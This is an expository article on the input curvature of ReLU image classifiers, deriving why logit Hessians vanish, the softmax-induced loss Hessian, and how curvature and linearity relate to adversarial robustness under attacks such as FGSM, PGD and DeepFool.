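# Input curvature of ReLU networks and what it implies for adversarial robustness

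## Background: ReLU networks, adversarial examples and curvature

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose internal units leave positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. These networks became standard in image recognition during the 2010s, and much of the research on adversarial examples uses them. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that has been deliberately changed by a small amount so that a network misclassifies it. The input curvature of a network describes how its output bends as the input changes, and several research groups have linked it to how vulnerable the network is to adversarial examples.

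### The classifier and its decision boundary

A classifier assigns one of K labels to an input x. For an image, x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A feed-forward network transforms this list in layers, each of which uses only the output of earlier layers. With two hidden layers the computation is

h₁ = max{0, W₁x + b₁}, h₂ = max{0, W₂h₁ + b₂}, z = W₃h₂ + b₃.

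The matrices W and vectors b hold the weights, which training adjusts. The maximum acts on each entry separately. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a rectifier unit as either constant at zero or linear. An input's activation pattern is the record of which units are on or off for that input. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, where the output is an affine function of x, meaning a fixed matrix times x plus a constant. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ such regions, and they meet at kinks, where some unit switches.

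A simple example of a ReLU network in one dimension is the function g(x) = max{0, x} − 2·max{0, x − 1}, which needs two ReLU units. Its graph is flat up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and then falls with slope −1, so it has three straight pieces and two kinks.

The K entries of z are the logits, one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ), which serve as probabilities. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log pᵢ, where i is the correct class. This equals −zᵢ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is close to zero when the correct logit is far above the others and grows as the gap shrinks. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the prediction nor the loss. Multiplying every logit by ten keeps the prediction the same but changes the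 loss and its gradient, which matters for some of the attacks below.

The margin function F(x) = zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x) compares the correct class i with another class j. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the decision boundary between the two classes as the set of inputs where F(x) = 0. A ten-class network has nine margin functions for each image, and it misclassifies the image when the smallest of them is negative. With only two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−F)). A margin of 2 gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, compared with a probability of 0.5 and a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on the boundary.

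### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small vector r that changes the label a network gives an input x, although a person would see the same object in x and x + r. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020), a review of the field, describes two versions of the problem. In the first, the attacker looks for the shortest r that moves x across the decision boundary. The length of this r is the distance from x to the boundary, and the average distance over many inputs is one measure of robustness. In the second, the attacker looks for the r that raises the loss most while having length at most ε, the attacker's budget. This version leads to robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Random noise is a much weaker test, because most networks still classify inputs correctly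 after random changes far larger than the adversarial ones that cause errors.

The length of r depends on the norm. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of r. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so limiting it caps the change to each pixel value but not the number of pixels changed.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Files store each value as an integer from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive it divided by 255. The usual l-infinity budget is 8/255, about 0.031, which some papers write as 8. A colour value of 120 may therefore become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may change at once. If they all change by the full amount, the perturbation has an l2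 length of about 1.74. This is over three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5 on the same images, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the norm and budget are reported with it.

### Attacks and adversarial training

Researchers in this area also use adversarial attacks as measuring tools. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x)). If the loss were linear in x, no other perturbation within the same l-infinity budget could raise it more.

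Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 20 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 as their hardest test on CIFAR-10.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), searches for the nearest decision boundary instead of working within a perturbation budget. It replaces each margin function with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest point where one of those approximations is zero, and repeats until the label changes. For a two-class affine classifier, the first step is the shortest one to the boundary, with length |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖. On a deep network the search is greedy, so its perturbation may be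 longer than the true distance to the boundary.

AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically with FAB, which searches for minimal perturbations, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They tested the ensemble on more than 50 published models and lowered the robust accuracy of 13 by over ten percentage points.

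Some of those earlier overestimates came from gradient masking, where uninformative gradients make an attack fail even though adversarial examples exist. One CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined had logits so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanished at almost every pixel value, leaving PGD with little gradient to use. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack much more effective. Even a good attack can miss a perturbation that exists, so robust accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

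Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as finding the weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has chosen, for each training image, the perturbation within the budget that maximises the loss. In practice, they ran seven steps of PGD on each training image and updated the weights on the result. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained in the ordinary way, scored 94.9% on unperturbed images and 0.0% under a 20-step attack with the same budget.

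Robust accuracy has risen considerably since. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) reviewed the 98 models that the RobustBench leaderboard lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however large the models become. In a small experiment, they estimated that human accuracy would level off there too, because some of the perturbed images no longer fit their original labels.

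### Gradient, Hessian and step size

Comparing a one-step attack with a many-step attack gives a hint about curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 with a budget of 4, half the usual one. The network kept 38.0% accuracy under the one-step attack, FGSM, but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After further training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. Recomputing the gradient at each step therefore made the attack much stronger before the further training, but only slightly stronger afterward. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this change to a large drop in curvature, meaning that the gradient of the network's loss changes less around each image.

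Along a straight line through an image, the loss can be plotted as a curve against the distance from the image. The first derivative is the slope of this curve, and the second derivative is the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose the loss at the image is 0.6 below the level at which the prediction flips, and the slope there is 1. If the curve is straight, the attacker must travel a distance of 0.6. If it bends upwards with a constant second derivative of 4, the loss rises by r + 2r² over a distance r, so a distance of about 0.35 is enough. Both curves have the same height and slope at the image, so the loss and its gradient there are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

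With 3,072 inputs the slope becomes the gradient, a vector with one entry per input. The second derivative becomes the Hessian H, a symmetric 3,072 × 3,072 table whose entry in row a and column b is the rate at which the slope in input a changes as input b changes. For a small change r to the input x, the loss at x + r is approximately ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·r + ½ rᵀHr. The eigenvalues of H are the second derivatives of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors. If an eigenvalue is large and positive, the loss bends sharply upwards along its eigenvector.

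Computing all of H is expensive, so researchers often estimate its effect in a chosen direction v by taking the gradient at two points, subtracting, and dividing by the size of the step:

Hv ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hv) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h.

As h shrinks towards zero, this approaches the pointwise curvature wherever the second derivatives exist. With h fixed, it is a finite-scale curvature, which can differ greatly from the pointwise curvature without either being wrong. For example, the function g from above has zero second derivative at x = 0.9, on its rising piece, and any step shorter than 0.1 also gives zero. A step of 0.2 crosses the kink at x = 1, where the slope drops from 1 to −1, and the estimate is −2/0.2 = −10. A step of 1 crosses the same kink and gives −2.

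### What "curvature" refers to

Papers on robustness use "curvature" for at least three quantities. One is the curvature of the logits, which is the Hessian of some logit zₖ, or of a margin function F, with respect to the input.

The curvature of the loss is the Hessian of ℓ with respect to the input, and it includes curvature added by softmax and the logarithm. A two-class classifier with a single input and F(x) = x has no logit curvature anywhere, but its loss log(1 + exp(−x)) has a second derivative of 0.25 on the boundary, x = 0. At x = 10, where the classifier is very confident, the second derivative is below 0.0001. Loss curvature therefore depends on confidence as well as on how the logits change with the input.

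On CIFAR-10, the decision boundary between two classes is generally a 3,071-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space, and its principal curvatures measure how much it bends along perpendicular directions within the surface. Where F is smooth and its gradient is not zero, Paiton and colleagues derive these curvatures from the second derivatives of F in directions tangent to the boundary, divided by the length of the gradient of F. For example, the boundary of F(x₁, x₂) = 4 − x₁² − x₂² is a circle of radius 2. The second derivative of F tangent to the circle is −2 and the gradient there has length 4, so the boundary has a curvature of ½ in absolute value, which is one over the radius. Multiplying F by ten makes the logit curvature ten times as large but does not change the circle. A curved function can also have a flat boundary. The function F(x₁, x₂) = exp(x₁) − 1 is curved everywhere,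 but it is zero exactly on the straight line x₁ = 0.

Input curvature is also distinct from curvature with respect to the weights, which is studied in a separate literature on "flat minima" in training. A ReLU network can have zero curvature in its input and nonzero curvature in its weights. For example, a network with one input and one hidden unit computes w₂·max{0, w₁x}. When the unit is active, the output is w₁w₂x, which is linear in x but has a mixed second derivative of x with respect to the two weights.

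### The puzzle

The exact curvature of a ReLU network's logits is zero almost everywhere, because the logits are affine in a neighbourhood of every input that is not on a kink. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Yet Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) show curved decision boundaries for ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks and flatter ones after training on adversarial examples, and they link low curvature of the loss to robustness. They acknowledge in a footnote that ReLU makes the Hessian of the logits exactly zero, call that result "very local", and measure curvature over a finite step instead. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also treat ReLU networks as approximately smooth at scales coarser than the linear regions, but point out that an input's distance from the boundary determines how easy it is to attack, whatever the boundary's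 shape. Paiton and colleagues report that boundary curvature and adversarial vulnerability rise together. They measured this on networks with ELU, an activation similar to ReLU but without the kink, and list ReLU among the cases left for future work.

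## Which second derivatives vanish, and which do not

### One activation pattern, one affine map

Take the network with two hidden layers written out above, and an input x at which no ReLU unit receives exactly zero. Each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, which amounts to multiplying the value by 1 or by 0. Let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every first-layer unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, and let D₂ do the same for the second layer. At x, the network computes

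h₁ = D₁(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = D₂(W₂h₁ + b₂), z = W₃h₂ + b₃.

Substituting each line into the next gives

z = Ax + c, with A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and c = W₃D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + b₃.

A and c depend on the input only through D₁ and D₂, which record the activation pattern, so the network is a single affine map on all inputs with the same pattern. Row k of A is the gradient of logit k, so backpropagation can compute it without multiplying out the matrices.

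The same substitution gives the shape of the linear region. A first-layer unit is on where its entry of W₁x + b₁ is positive, which is a half-space (one side of a hyperplane). Once D₁ is fixed, the input to each second-layer unit is also affine in x, so that unit's state also restricts x to a half-space. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, apply this argument to a network of any depth and find that the region is a polytope, the intersection of one half-space per ReLU unit. For the one-dimensional function g from the background, the pattern "first unit on, second unit off" gives x > 0 and x < 1, and g(x) = x on that interval.

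A kink requires a unit to switch, but a change of pattern does not always change the affine map. For example, max{0, x} − max{0, −x} equals x everywhere, although both of its units switch at zero. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) makes the general point that a network may stay the same linear function across neighbouring regions with different patterns.

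### Which layers preserve this

Image networks contain other layers besides matrix multiplications and ReLU units, but Croce and colleagues find that most of the usual layers are affine. A convolution is multiplication by a matrix with many repeated and zero entries. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of values with its mean, is also multiplication by a fixed matrix. A residual connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, and the sum of two affine functions is affine.

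Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch. If the second of four values is the largest, the layer multiplies the patch by the row (0, 1, 0, 0), and continues to until another value overtakes the second. The activation pattern must therefore also include which entry is largest in each patch. Max-pooling adds no new kind of behaviour, since it can be written with ReLUs using max{a, b} = a + max{0, b − a}.

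Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each internal value and divides by a standard deviation. At test time both are constants stored with the network, so the layer is affine. During training they are computed from the current batch of images, which includes x. Changing x then changes the divisor, so the logits are no longer piecewise affine in x. With smooth activations or the softmax inside attention layers, the logits are not piecewise affine even at test time.

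### Kinks have measure zero

The derivation left out inputs at which some unit receives exactly zero. Within a region where all earlier units keep their state, the input to a given unit is an affine function of x. The unit can switch inside that region only if this function is not constant, and then only on a hyperplane. A network has finitely many units and activation patterns, so its kinks lie on finitely many pieces of hyperplane, which together have measure zero.

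In statements about ReLU networks, "almost everywhere" means everywhere except on a set of zero volume. An image drawn from any continuous distribution over pixel values lands on a kink with probability zero. Every image off the kinks has a small ball around it that lies inside one linear region.

Inside that ball the gradient of each logit is constant, so every second derivative is zero. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) states that, for any piecewise affine activation, the Hessian of the output is zero away from the points where units switch. The margin function F is a difference of two logits, so its second derivatives are also zero inside the ball.

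Within a linear region where the gradient of F is not zero, the decision boundary F(x) = 0 is also flat, because it is part of a hyperplane. *Some Geometrical and Topological Properties of DNNs' Decision Boundaries* (Liu and Shen, 2020) derives a curvature formula for boundaries with two inputs, assuming smooth activations. The formula also applies inside such a region, where it gives zero because every term of its numerator contains a second derivative of F.

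### The loss does have second derivatives

Some papers state this result too broadly. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the input Hessian of ReLU networks as zero ("the second-order derivative is zero"). It then uses a non-zero formula for the Hessian of the loss and trains networks to keep that Hessian's largest eigenvalue small. The input Hessian is zero for the logits, but the non-zero formula is correct for the cross-entropy loss.

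To derive the formula, let wₖ be the gradient of logit k, and let W, without a subscript, be the matrix whose columns are w₁ to w_K. This is the Jacobian of the logits with one column per class, or the transpose of A. Let p be the vector of softmax probabilities and y the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss is

∇ℓ = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)wₖ = W(p − y).

Both factors may change with x, so differentiating again gives two terms:

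∇²ℓ = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ.

The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ describes how softmax responds to its inputs. A small rise in logit j raises pⱼ at the rate pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and lowers every other pₖ at the rate pⱼpₖ. The last sum contains the Hessians of the logits, which are zero inside a linear region. What remains is

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

Yao, Gholami and colleagues used this chain-rule argument in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) to establish the sign and rank of H. Singla, Wallace and colleagues then gave the explicit formula in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019). The formula does not contain the label y, so an image has the same loss Hessian whichever class is correct.

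Along a direction v of length one, logit k rises at the rate sₖ = wₖ·v, and the second derivative of the loss is

vᵀHv = Σₖ pₖsₖ² − (Σₖ pₖsₖ)².

This is the variance of the slopes sₖ when class k has probability pₖ. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their logits have slopes −2, 3 and 0. The mean slope is −0.3 and the mean squared slope is 5.1, so the second derivative of the loss in that direction is 5.1 − (−0.3)² = 5.01. If all logits rise at the same rate, the loss doesn't change and the variance is zero.

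A variance is never negative, so H is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) uses the same covariance matrix for second derivatives with respect to the weights. For these derivatives, the formula is incomplete in deep networks because the logits also have nonzero second derivatives, as in the earlier example w₁w₂x.

H also has low rank. Yao and colleagues bound the rank by the number of classes K, and the bound tightens to K − 1 because diag(p) − ppᵀ maps the all-ones vector to zero. So on CIFAR-10, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are nonzero.

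Singla and colleagues used the Hessian's low rank to make the computation practical. At the usual size, a photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, has 150,528 input values, so the full input Hessian would have more than 22 billion entries. They instead obtained the eigenvalues from a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Each decomposition took about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network.

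### Loss curvature and confidence

With two classes the formula reduces to

H = p(1 − p) ∇F ∇Fᵀ,

where p is the probability of either class. The only non-zero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖∇F‖², and its eigenvector points along the gradient of F. For a gradient of length 10, the eigenvalue falls quickly as the network becomes more confident:

| Probability of the correct class | Margin F | Distance to the boundary if F stays affine | Largest eigenvalue of H |
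|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.22 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

All four rows may describe points in a single linear region, on one straight line towards the boundary. F has zero curvature at each point, and the 250-fold difference in loss curvature comes entirely from softmax.

Rescaling the logits has a similarly large effect on the eigenvalue. Multiplying them by ten does not move the boundary, but it raises the eigenvalue there from 25 to 2,500. At the point where p was 0.9, it lowers the eigenvalue from 9 to about 0.000003.

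With many classes, Singla and colleagues show that a confident network's loss bends mainly along its own gradient. They assume that the network predicts the correct class with a probability pᵢ near one and that the other classes share the rest equally, each receiving ε. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ then has one eigenvalue of about Kε, K − 2 eigenvalues of about ε, and one that is zero. Keeping only the largest gives

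H ≈ ∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ / (1 − pᵢ).

This last step also requires that W not magnify the smaller eigenvalues much more than the largest. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a prediction, provided a check. For 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, including the Hessian changed the maps little when the network was confident and a lot when it was not.

Yao and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of H directly. They trained a small convolutional ReLU network on CIFAR-10 with eight batch sizes (the number of images per weight update). The eigenvalue ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 on training images and from 100 to 240 on test images. Confidence probably explains much of the gap, because the networks reached a training loss of 0.001 or less but classified only 77% to 79% of test images correctly.

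These eigenvalues did not predict robustness. The network trained with batches of 512 had a largest eigenvalue of 100 on test images, compared with 235 for the one trained with batches of 32. It also had a smaller loss gradient. But its accuracy under FGSM with l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.02 was only 12.9%, compared with 31.2% for the other network. Yao and colleagues found no difference between the two networks under a ten-step attack, though they did not run the stronger attacks that are now standard.

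They also tried to use H in an attack, by moving along H⁻¹∇ℓ instead of ∇ℓ. On another CIFAR-10 network, a gradient step of fixed l2 length reduced accuracy to 12.4%, while a second-order step of the same length reduced it only to 22.9%. One explanation they offer is that H has low rank. H is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse, and their solver had to approximate one.

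### Positive semidefinite almost everywhere, but not convex

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A twice-differentiable function is convex if its Hessian is positive semidefinite everywhere. The loss of a ReLU network meets this condition only almost everywhere, so it may not be convex.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the gap with a sum of two step functions, which is not convex even though its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. A ReLU network is continuous, so it has no such steps, but g illustrates the same gap. Let the margin be F(x) = −g(x), so that the loss is log(1 + exp(g(x))). The second derivative of the loss is never negative away from the kinks at 0 and 1. However, the loss is 0.69 at x = 0, 1.31 at x = 1 and 0.69 at x = 2, so it is not convex, because the line between the two outer points passes below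 the loss at x = 1. The slope of the loss drops from positive to negative at x = 1, and the second derivative at nearby points does not reflect this drop.

Within a single linear region the loss is convex, so it never falls below its linear approximation. If the loss at a point further away is below that approximation, the path to that point must have crossed a kink.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the search for an adversarial perturbation is "saddle-free" almost everywhere because H has no negative eigenvalues, but this does not make the search easy. In the example, an attack that climbs the loss from x = 0.5 stops at the peak at x = 1, and in a larger network there may be higher peaks nearby.

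### The curvature at the kinks

A ReLU network bends only at its kinks, where the ordinary second derivative does not exist. Distribution theory extends differentiation to these points by defining a derivative through its effect under an integral.

In one dimension, the slope of max{0, x} jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Its second derivative in the sense of distributions is the Dirac delta δ(x), which is zero away from x = 0 and has a total integral of 1. For any smooth function φ that vanishes outside a bounded interval, integrating by parts twice gives ∫ max{0, x} φ″(x) dx = φ(0), which is also the integral of φ against δ. The second derivative of g is δ(x) − 2δ(x − 1), where each coefficient is the jump in slope at that kink.

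With more than one input, suppose F has gradients a and a′ on two neighbouring linear regions. The regions meet along a facet, a flat piece of hyperplane, whose unit normal n points from the first region into the second. Because F is continuous, its two affine pieces agree on the facet and have the same slope in every direction within it. The gradients can therefore differ only along the normal, so a′ − a = tn for some number t. The Hessian on the facet is the matrix t nnᵀ multiplied by a Dirac delta spread over the facet. It has rank one, and it is positive if the slope along n increases across the facet and negative if it decreases.

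Aziznejad, Campos and Unser (2021), in *Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation*, turn this into a measure of how much a function bends in total. For a smooth function they integrate the size of the Hessian. For a continuous piecewise linear function they prove that the measure equals

Σ over facets of ‖a′ − a‖ × (area of the facet).

The total variation of the gradient is zero only if the function is affine throughout. Integrating the pointwise Hessian of the logits, by contrast, gives zero for every ReLU network.

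Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, integrate the distributional Hessian along a path between two inputs to find the change in the gradient, as one would with an ordinary second derivative. The integral is the sum of the gradient's jumps, one at each kink the path crosses. No jump is larger than the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, so the weights and the number of kinks crossed limit how much the gradient can change.

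Standard differentiation software omits these terms. It sets the second derivative of ReLU to zero at every input, so it returns exactly zero for the Hessian of the logits and W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ for the Hessian of the loss. A finite difference taken across a kink does capture the jump in the gradient, as in the earlier example with g. The curvature studies discussed later rely on such finite-scale measurements.

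### A boundary that the local picture misses

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units shows how much can lie beyond a kink. Let

F(x₁, x₂) = max{0, x₁} + 3·max{0, x₂} − 1,

and take the input (0.2, −0.1). There F = 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8, so the network chooses class j. Suppose that j is the correct class for this input. The margin is then −F, which has the same boundary.

The first unit is on and the second is off, so in this linear region F = x₁ − 1. Its gradient is (1, 0) and its Hessian is zero. If this formula held everywhere, the boundary would be the line x₁ = 1, at a distance of 0.8.

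The second unit switches on at x₂ = 0, which is 0.1 away. Beyond that line, F = x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 and the gradient is (1, 3). The distance from (0.2, −0.1) to the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 1 is |0.2 − 0.3 − 1| / √10, or about 0.35. The nearest point on that line is (0.31, 0.23), where both units are on, so it lies on the true boundary. The other pieces of the boundary are further away. The local linear model therefore overestimates the distance to the boundary by a factor of 2.3.

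Along the straight path to that point, F rises at first with a slope of 0.32. After a distance of 0.105, the path crosses the kink and the slope increases tenfold to 3.16.

The exact Hessian of the loss does not reveal the danger either. The network gives class j a probability of 0.69, so p(1 − p) is about 0.21, and

H ≈ 0.21 × [1 0; 0 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The loss bends along x₁ and is flat along x₂. Both the gradient and the Hessian at this input imply that changing x₂ has no effect, although most of the shortest adversarial perturbation consists of a change in x₂.

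Attacks that rely on local gradients go wrong in the same way. DeepFool's first step reaches the boundary at (1, −0.1), so the search ends there with a perturbation of length 0.8. PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5, starting at the input, moves only along x₁ and never reaches the boundary, even though a perturbation of length 0.35 is enough. Starting PGD from a random point with x₂ > 0 would solve the problem, because the gradient there has a nonzero x₂ component.

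Unlike the pointwise Hessian of F, the distributional Hessian has a term of size 1 along the line x₁ = 0 and a term of size 3 along the line x₂ = 0. Each line has length 2 inside the disc of radius 1 around the origin, so the total-variation measure of Aziznejad and colleagues is 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 8 there, with no contribution from the pointwise Hessian.

Zero pointwise curvature does not limit the larger shape of a function or its decision boundary. A ReLU network can represent any continuous piecewise linear function exactly, including one whose decision boundary is a regular 100-sided polygon drawn around a circle of radius 2. Every side has zero curvature, and no point of the polygon is more than 0.001 from the circle. The boundary turns by 3.6 degrees at each corner, and the corners are about 0.126 apart, so it turns by about half a radian per unit of length on average, which matches the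 curvature of the circle.

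## Theorems linking linearity and curvature to robustness

### Distance to a flat boundary

An affine margin function F(x) = w·x + b has the same gradient w everywhere, and its decision boundary is a hyperplane. A perturbation r changes F by w·r, which is at most ‖w‖‖r‖ in absolute value by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. To bring F to zero, r must have length at least |F(x)|/‖w‖, and the perturbation −F(x)w/‖w‖² has exactly this length. The result is the linear distance formula:

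distance = |F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖.

In the l-infinity norm, the denominator becomes ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this distance as a normalised margin. Rescaling F does not change the distance, so a large margin or a small gradient alone does not indicate robustness.

For a ReLU network, the formula uses the affine function of the linear region containing x. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the result is exact if it is no larger than the distance from x to the edge of that region. Otherwise, the true decision boundary may be closer than the formula predicts, as in the two-input example of the previous section.

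### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes theirs as the first explanation of this kind. They argued that if an attacker may change every input by up to ε, a linear score can change by as much as ε‖w‖₁, which grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score can change by 0.96. With the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet photograph and the same average weight, it can change by 47.

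Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, infer from the hypothesis that adversarial examples should be common and that simple algorithms should find them, because the gradient at x still points towards the boundary some distance away. Experiments are consistent with both predictions.

Only the second consequence follows from linearity alone. Linearity makes adversarial examples easy to find, but their distance depends on the ratio of the margin to the gradient's length. For example, if two affine classifiers both have a margin of 1 at x, and their gradients have lengths 0.1 and 10, their boundaries are at distances of 10 and 0.1 from x. One gradient step finds the nearest boundary point of either classifier, but only the one with the larger gradient is easy to fool with a small perturbation.

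Other theorems explain, without using linearity, why adversarial examples are common. If inputs are spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere and a classifier assigns a fixed share of them to each of two classes, most inputs lie close to the decision boundary, whatever its shape. Montanari and Wu point out that this does not explain why a method as simple as FGSM finds adversarial examples.

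### The arithmetic of high dimension

The ratio of margin to slope is small for a linear function whose weights have nothing to do with the input. If w points in a random direction, the cosine of the angle between w and x is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. Then |w·x| is about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, and the distance to the boundary is about

‖x‖ / √d.

This distance is 1.8% of the input's length for d = 3,072 and 0.26% for an ImageNet photograph. The cosine multiplied by √d is approximately standard normal, so for d = 3,072 the boundary lies within 3.5% of the input's length in about 95% of cases.

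The quantity ‖x‖/√d is also the root mean square of the pixel values. If it is 0.5, the typical adversarial perturbation has an l2 length of 0.5, the same as the usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10. An l-infinity attacker needs to change each pixel value by only about 0.011, or 2.9/255, well below the usual budget of 8/255.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) note in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, with high probability, changing the sign of a random linear function at x requires a perturbation of length at least on the order of ‖x‖/√d.

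### Networks with random weights

Between 2020 and 2022, four papers extended this arithmetic from linear functions to networks with random weights, as networks have before training. The networks are fully connected, with no biases and a single output f whose sign gives the predicted class. The input x is fixed and has length √d, and the weights are scaled so that values inside the network neither grow nor shrink much from layer to layer. The output f(x) and the length of its gradient are then both of constant order. If f were linear, an adversarial example would lie at a constant distance from x, which is tiny compared with √d.

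The remaining step is to show that f is close enough to linear over that distance. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use the inequality

|f(x + u) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·u| ≤ ‖u‖ · sup ‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖,

where the supremum is over all v no longer than u. It contains no second derivatives, so it applies to ReLU networks. The linear prediction is accurate if the finite-scale curvature is small at the scale of the perturbation.

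The earliest of the four results is from Daniely and Schacham (2020), *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They assumed a constant number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. They proved that, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimal steps) changes the sign of the output over a path of length ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

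The proof counts the units that can switch off in a ball of radius about √(log d) around x. Moving within this ball changes the vector of inputs to each layer's units by at most a constant times √(log d), so the squared changes in those inputs sum to at most about log d. A unit whose input is clearly positive at x switches off only if that input falls by at least a constant, so only about log d such units per layer can switch off. The many units that remain on keep the length of the gradient above a positive constant throughout the ball. This condition is weaker than near-linearity because it allows the gradient to change direction, and gradient flow follows those changes.

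Daniely and Schacham also attacked networks trained to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 neurons per hidden layer. They scaled the images so that ‖x‖ = √d. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the requirement that layers shrink, for networks with one hidden layer:

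f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗ max{0, wₗ·x}.

Here k is the number of hidden units, each aₗ is +1 or −1 at random, and each wₗ is a random vector of length about 1. The ReLU theorem assumes that k exceeds d by a factor of about log² d and stays below roughly exp(d^0.24). Under these conditions, one gradient step of constant length changes the sign of the output with high probability.

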